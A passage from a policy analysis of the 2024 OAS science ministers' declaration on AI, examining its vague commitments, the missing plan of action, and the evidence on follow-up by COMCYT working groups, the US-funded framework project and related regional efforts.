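The preamble has a single line on risks, in which the ministers are "concerned with the risks associated with the uses of AI technologies" but do not say which ones. Elsewhere in the preamble they mention the impact on the workforce and quote older passages on privacy and information manipulation, but no operative paragraph deals with a specific danger. The OAS press release names bias and privacy violations, though as risks that the US-funded project should reduce. A draft of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 goes further than the declaration and refers to the improper or malicious design, development and use of AI systems.

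The declaration does not mention the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build and many OAS countries will use without having any part in their development. The ministers did not ask for tests before release, reports of serious incidents, or a common approach to the companies. Paragraph 12 mentions risk management frameworks, but only as a subject for training.

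### The case for a broad text, and the case against

The OAS includes the United States and Brazil as well as small Caribbean islands with few officials to spare for AI. Detailed rules that suited the first two would be of little use to the islands, and might have prevented agreement. *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, supports this reasoning. It describes countries trying to protect rights, encourage innovation and keep their sovereignty all at once, and favours proportionate and adaptable regulation over uniform solutions. Broad wording also stays relevant longer. If the ministers had copied details from the American order, the model for their text would have been gone within weeks.

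Differences between countries are a good reason to leave the content of national rules open, but they do not explain why the ministers did not set a date for their own agenda or name a country to lead a working group. The ministers had been this specific before, with the Lima deadline for national science policies and the Youth Academy's target.

States can also agree on a definition by consensus. The UN has far more members than the OAS, and they are at least as unequal, yet they agreed on what they meant by "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. In 2026, delegates from more than 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries agreed on the Santo Domingo Declaration at a summit on AI ethics. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, a SciDev.Net report, describes a roadmap for 2026–2027 and a new regional group of specialists to deal with a specific risk, disinformation and AI. The comparison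 is imperfect because the summit was smaller than the OAS and did not need the agreement of the United States.

More precise wording in the 2024 declaration would not have guaranteed results, as the missed Lima deadline showed, but readers would have had much more to ask about if the ministers fell short. The broad wording is reasonable in paragraph 3, where countries need room to adapt, but in paragraphs 2 and 14 it mainly makes it harder to hold the ministers to their own plans.

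### The missing plan of action

The ministers adopted a plan of action, which one would expect to set out dates and responsibilities. They refer to it in paragraphs 14, 15 and 16, and the OAS lists it among the outcomes of the meeting, but its text does not appear to be public. The OAS page includes the agenda, the white paper and the guide for speakers, but not the declaration or the plan.

Without a copy of the plan, it is therefore not possible to say which activities it contains, when they are due or who is to carry them out. Kim Osborne, then head of SEDI, said at the meeting that the two texts should foster joint action among member states and industry, but she was describing their purpose, not specific activities.

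OAS document codes may help in finding any plan of action from the science ministers' meeting. The labour ministers' 2021 declaration is coded CIDI/TRABAJO/DEC.1/21, and their plan of action from the same meeting is CIDI/TRABAJO/doc.5/21 rev.1. If the science ministers' staff followed the same practice, the plan will have a "doc." code that begins with CIDI/REMCYT-VII and ends in /24, so a search for a second "DEC." will not find it.

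The plan of action is easy to confuse with COMCYT's work plan for 2025–2027, which is a separate document. In March 2025 LACCEI (2025), the bulletin of a consortium of engineering schools in Latin America and the Caribbean, announced a meeting to define the work plan, with "concrete actions, projects, and activities". The work plan is supposed to help carry out both the declaration and the plan of action, and its preliminary draft was a "living, flexible working document" that COMCYT's officers could still change. The ministers did not adopt the work plan in Washington, so any activity that appears only in it is COMCYT's choice and does not commit the ministers.

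## What was done after the 2024 declaration, and how to check it

Two years after the Washington meeting, the public record contains a project launch, a planning meeting, a signed memorandum and a round table, but very little finished work. The rest may not have been done, or it may exist in unpublished files in Washington or Lima. Showing that something was not done requires proof, such as a missed deadline or an official's admission. The ministers set no deadlines, so hardly anything in the declaration can yet be counted as not done.

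| Means of delivery | Evidence to look for | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two COMCYT working groups | Lists of members, minutes, published work | Established on paper; no public record of members, meetings or work |
| US-funded AI policy project | Payments after January 2025; a published model framework | Launched; fate of the grant unsettled; no public record of a model |
| SEDI's memorandum with ParlAmericas | Joint courses for legislators, draft legislation | Signed in 2025; results unclear |
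| Eighth ministers' meeting | A resolution that names the host and date | Not yet due; no public record of a host or date |

### The two working groups

The ministers did not say which countries would join the group on governance models or the one on regional cooperation. COMCYT's planning meeting in early 2025 was the obvious place to settle this. According to LACCEI's *Bulletin 054, March 2025* (2025), all delegations could take part, and the committee's partner organisations were invited. A final version of the 2025–2027 work plan should list each group's members and what it is to produce, but none seems to be public.

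Three accountability reports from Peru's science council, CONCYTEC, do not mention COMCYT or the OAS in their lists of achievements or results sections, although Peru chairs the committee and one would expect the reports to mention the groups. The council's president signs these reports as sworn statements. CONCYTEC's *Rendición de cuentas de titulares por periodo anual* (2025) covers the whole of 2025, and its achievements include two projects with the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and steps towards joining the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The other two reports are both titled *Informe de transferencia de gestión del pliego*. The first (2025) covers 14 May to 13 October 2025, and the second (2026) covers 18 February to 28 July 2026.

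These reports are detailed enough that one includes a course on stingless bees that trained 43 people, and chairing a committee for the whole hemisphere seems at least as worth mentioning. Its omission is therefore some evidence that the council had little to report. It is not proof, because the reports follow a national template and mainly concern Peru's own science system. They also do not cover the first seven weeks of 2026 or anything since late July.

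Money may be part of the explanation, because the working groups depend on what each state can spare and the country in the chair has less each year. According to CONCYTEC, its 2026 budget was 214.5 million soles, 24.1 million less than its initial budget for 2025, and it expects to lose another 34.9 million in 2027. Together the two cuts would equal about a quarter of the initial 2025 budget.

The *Informe final de gestión* (2026) from Costa Rica's science ministry, MICITT, records $100,000 from the OAS for a network of community innovation laboratories, which grew to 26 sites. This is practical cooperation with a country that is a vice-chair of COMCYT, but it is not working group activity.

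A little more is known about the plan of action that the groups are supposed to help carry out. LACCEI, the consortium of engineering schools, had three representatives in Washington. According to their account in LACCEI's *Bulletin 053, January 2025* (2025), the plan focuses on four things:

- coherent AI governance and interoperability;
- institutional capacity and AI skills;
- research and innovation;
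- respect for human rights.

These headings do not show what anyone has to do or by when. LACCEI, a partner organisation, has a clearer public list of tasks than the two groups the ministers set up. Its list for the next three years includes supporting the Youth Academy, carrying out foresight studies and helping to build "a common baseline for understanding AI in the Americas". In March 2025 it also announced a webinar on AI and the circular economy with the centre in Córdoba.

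A reader who needs a firm answer could ask the OAS section that serves COMCYT for the final work plan and each group's list of members. If the section replied that no such lists existed, the reader could conclude that this step was not done, rather than only that there is no public record of it.

The OAS's AI Task Force, which dates from June 2026, is a separate body that deals with the organisation's own use of AI. Its meetings and documents are therefore not evidence that either working group is active.

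### The US-funded policy framework

The most concrete route to a model framework was the project "Developing an Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework for the Americas". The United States and SEDI launched it on 12 December 2024, the day before the ministers adopted their declaration. The U.S. Mission to the OAS announced a grant of over $1.1 million and tasked SEDI with bringing together governments, companies and universities. ExecutiveGov's *OAS Unveils New AI Initiative* lists the areas of work as policy and institutional frameworks, AI standards, cross-sector collaboration, training, and good practices.

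SEDI's Kim Osborne was more definite about the result, calling a model regulatory framework "a centerpiece of this initiative" in the OAS press release. She placed it in a long OAS tradition of texts that countries can adapt. Readers can therefore check for a published document with provisions that a government could copy into a law or regulation. A conference report or a list of principles would not be enough.

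Divided among the 34 member states that LACCEI counts, $1.1 million is about $32,000 each. That would not pay for much separate advice to each country, so one common text was a sensible use of the money.

Within weeks of the launch, the donor, the United States, changed its policy. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid while officials reviewed it, and on 4 February he ordered a review of US membership in international organisations. The launch notices predate both orders, so they cannot show whether the United States paid the grant in full, ended it early or changed its purpose. This evidence does not support reporting the project as either cancelled or under way.

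Financial records should show whether the award was cancelled. Readers can look up the award and any later changes to it on USAspending, the US government's public database of federal awards. An end date moved earlier, or payments that stopped far below $1.1 million, would suggest cancellation. The OAS's accounts could confirm how much money it received.

No model framework from the project appears to be public. This does not show what happened to the grant, since even a fully funded project can be late or keep its drafts private.

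SEDI continued to work on the subject, holding a round table on AI governance at OAS headquarters on 12 November 2025 with experts, public authorities and regional organisations. According to LACCEI's *Bulletin 060, November 2025* (2025), participants favoured flexible regulation and cooperation between the public and private sectors. The event is reasonable evidence that SEDI acted on paragraph 6 of the declaration, in which the ministers recommend that it facilitate this kind of dialogue.

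The round table is weaker evidence for a model framework. LACCEI reports that it produced "concrete recommendations" but does not list them. LACCEI links the recommendations to the OAS Strategic Plan for 2023–2025 and mentions neither the US grant nor the working groups. A reader would need an agenda or report connecting the event to the grant or the working groups to count it towards either.

### The memorandum with ParlAmericas

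ParlAmericas, the network of 35 national legislatures, signed a memorandum of understanding with SEDI in 2025, in connection with its delegation's visit to OAS headquarters. According to the Cámara de Diputados document, the two sides want to cooperate more closely on transformative technologies, including AI, and to support the region's capacity for governance.

The memorandum was therefore signed, but ParlAmericas lists earlier ones with the OAS from 2012 and 2016. The new one matters if it led to something that the older relationship would not have produced. An AI course for legislators that SEDI helped to teach would count, as would a version of the model framework drafted as a bill. Parliamentarians could also take part in Working Group 1, which would make up for their very small role in the declaration.

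ParlAmericas' *Democracy, Rights, and Development in the Americas and the Caribbean* (2026) reports on the network's visit to Washington on 17–19 March 2026 and is the first place to look for follow-up on AI. The visit alone would not be enough to show follow-up, because the network already sent delegations there before it signed.

A second place to look is ParlAmericas's own review of a decade of work with the OAS, which it prepared in response to a 2024 General Assembly resolution. The resolution asks the OAS's Secretariat for Strengthening Democracy, not SEDI, to report on activities with legislatures, so readers should also check SEDI's records before concluding that nothing happened.

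### The eighth meeting

The working groups would have to account for their work at the eighth ministers' meeting, which would fall in late 2027 under the three-year cycle. LACCEI lists reporting on earlier mandates as one of the purposes of these meetings.

The OAS page on the 2024 meeting lists "confirmation of host offers" among the outcomes. The plural suggests that more than one country was interested, but the page names none, and no host or date seems to have become public since. This is not yet a failure. In 2016, the General Assembly accepted Colombia's offer to host the November 2017 meeting in Medellín. On the same timetable, it would have accepted an offer for late 2027 at its 2026 session, so that year's resolutions are the first to check. The next document to look for is the CIDI resolution that convenes the ministers. Without a host, they could still meet at OAS headquarters,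 as they did in 2024.

### Two neighbouring efforts

In paragraph 17, the ministers ask SEDI to coordinate with other organisations and "avoid duplication of efforts". They knew duplication was a risk. In the preamble, they state that there is "no coordinated hemispheric effort" to use AI responsibly for development, and they acknowledge the inter-American network on digital government and the summits on AI ethics in Latin America and the Caribbean. Both the network and the summits have since made more progress, at least in public, than the ministers' own working groups.

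| | Science ministers | MIGDIA | AI ethics summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | OAS members, including the United States and Canada | OAS members, including the United States and Canada | More than 20 from Latin America and the Caribbean in 2026 |
| Support | SEDI | OAS Department for Effective Public Management | UNESCO and the development bank CAF |
| Follow-up | COMCYT, two working groups and a meeting about every three years | Working groups, regional forums and national round tables | A permanent working group and a promise of annual summits |
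| Outputs | Declaration and plan of action; no public model | Guidelines in 12 areas, a regional study and a model policy | Roadmap for 2026–2027, with several practical tools planned |

MIGDIA, the Inter-American Framework on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence, is the initiative behind the guidelines that went out for public consultation. Member states launched it in 2023 because governments were finding it hard to adopt models from outside the region, according to the OECD's *Inter-American Framework and Guidelines on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence (MIGDIA)* (2026). The OAS consultation page says the mandate for the guidelines comes from a 2024 General Assembly resolution on strengthening democracy.

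The overlap is greatest in the model policy. Two parts of the same organisation each undertook to prepare a model for governing AI. The work could be divided between them, since MIGDIA concentrates on data and public administration, while the US-funded project was to produce a regulatory framework that could also cover private companies. But no public document seems to set out this division, so a small ministry might reasonably wonder which text to use.

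Signs of coordination would include SEDI citing MIGDIA's guidelines in its own model, inviting the other department's experts to Working Group 1, or leaving data governance to MIGDIA altogether. For now, a government that wants an OAS text to work from would do better to start with MIGDIA, whose process and components are at least public. It should check that the model policy is final before relying on it.

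The ethics summits overlap less in membership but have much clearer follow-up. The first was held in Santiago in 2023, and the second, in Montevideo in 2024, set a first roadmap for 2024–2025. OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes the third summit, held on 25 and 26 June 2026, as a move from planning to implementation. The countries gave themselves twelve months to carry out the new roadmap. They also made their existing working group on AI ethics permanent and assigned it to monitor progress.

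They also named products that an outsider can look for, including a guide for responding quickly to disinformation incidents, an open online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. By mid-2027 it should be fairly easy to see which of these exist. The promise of annual summits is also easy to check, and there is some reason to doubt it, because two years passed between the second and third summits.

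The summits also seem to carry more weight as a reference point. A July 2026 regional position paper (Globethics, 2026) bases the region's ethical roadmap for AI on the three summit declarations and not on the OAS declaration. This shows that some people in the region now look to the summits first, but one paper does not prove that governments have forgotten the OAS text.

Unlike the summits, the OAS includes the United States and Canada. This could matter a great deal because many of the leading AI companies are American. A hemispheric working group could discuss access to information about AI systems with the government that has the most influence over the companies that make them. This advantage exists only if the US government wants to take part, and by early 2025 it was moving away from the approach in the declaration. If the OAS groups offer only general guidance for Latin America and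 the Caribbean, they will mostly repeat what the summits already do.

Other work overlaps too, such as the Inter-American Development Bank's paper on AI regulation, but overlap is not always wasteful. RIAL, the network of the region's labour ministries, brought the AI centres in Chile and Barranquilla into a workshop on technology and employment. One OAS process thus used expertise that another had assembled, which is close to what the ministers meant by synergies. The workshop was for training and discussion, so it is evidence of coordination but not of a policy change.

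### Symbolic compliance and the case for models

Critics often say that regional declarations bring only symbolic compliance. A government signs, sends an official to a workshop and reports both as progress, without changing its laws or its own use of AI. The loose wording of the 2024 declaration makes this easy, and no one is required to compare what the states did.

Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics for the region, discussed the Santo Domingo roadmap in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. She said the number of countries that turn the commitments into public policies matters more to UNESCO than the number of documents. By that standard, adoption alone does not make the summits' declarations or the OAS's a success.

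The reply is that adaptable models save work for countries with few staff. A ministry with two or three people on AI cannot easily study foreign laws, write definitions, design a supervisory body and consult companies all at once. A good model would give the ministry a draft to start from, with options for different legal systems, and it could drop whatever did not fit. Countries with stronger institutions lose nothing by ignoring the model, because it is voluntary. Osborne made a similar case at the launch of the US-funded project, speaking of frameworks that can fit each country's "unique national context".

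This is a good argument for publishing a model, but it gives little support to a declaration that has not visibly led to one. It also makes duplication more serious. Brazil can send different experts to COMCYT, MIGDIA and the ethics summits, but a small Caribbean state may have to send the same person to all three, or choose among them. Each extra process then takes time from the officials the models are supposed to help.

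Readers can partly check which side is right by reading each new AI law or strategy and asking its drafters what they used. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence of OAS influence, since many governments also borrow from the European Union, the OECD and UNESCO. A citation, or an unusual provision found only in the OAS model, would be much stronger evidence. If no government can point to either by the eighth meeting, the critics will have the better case.
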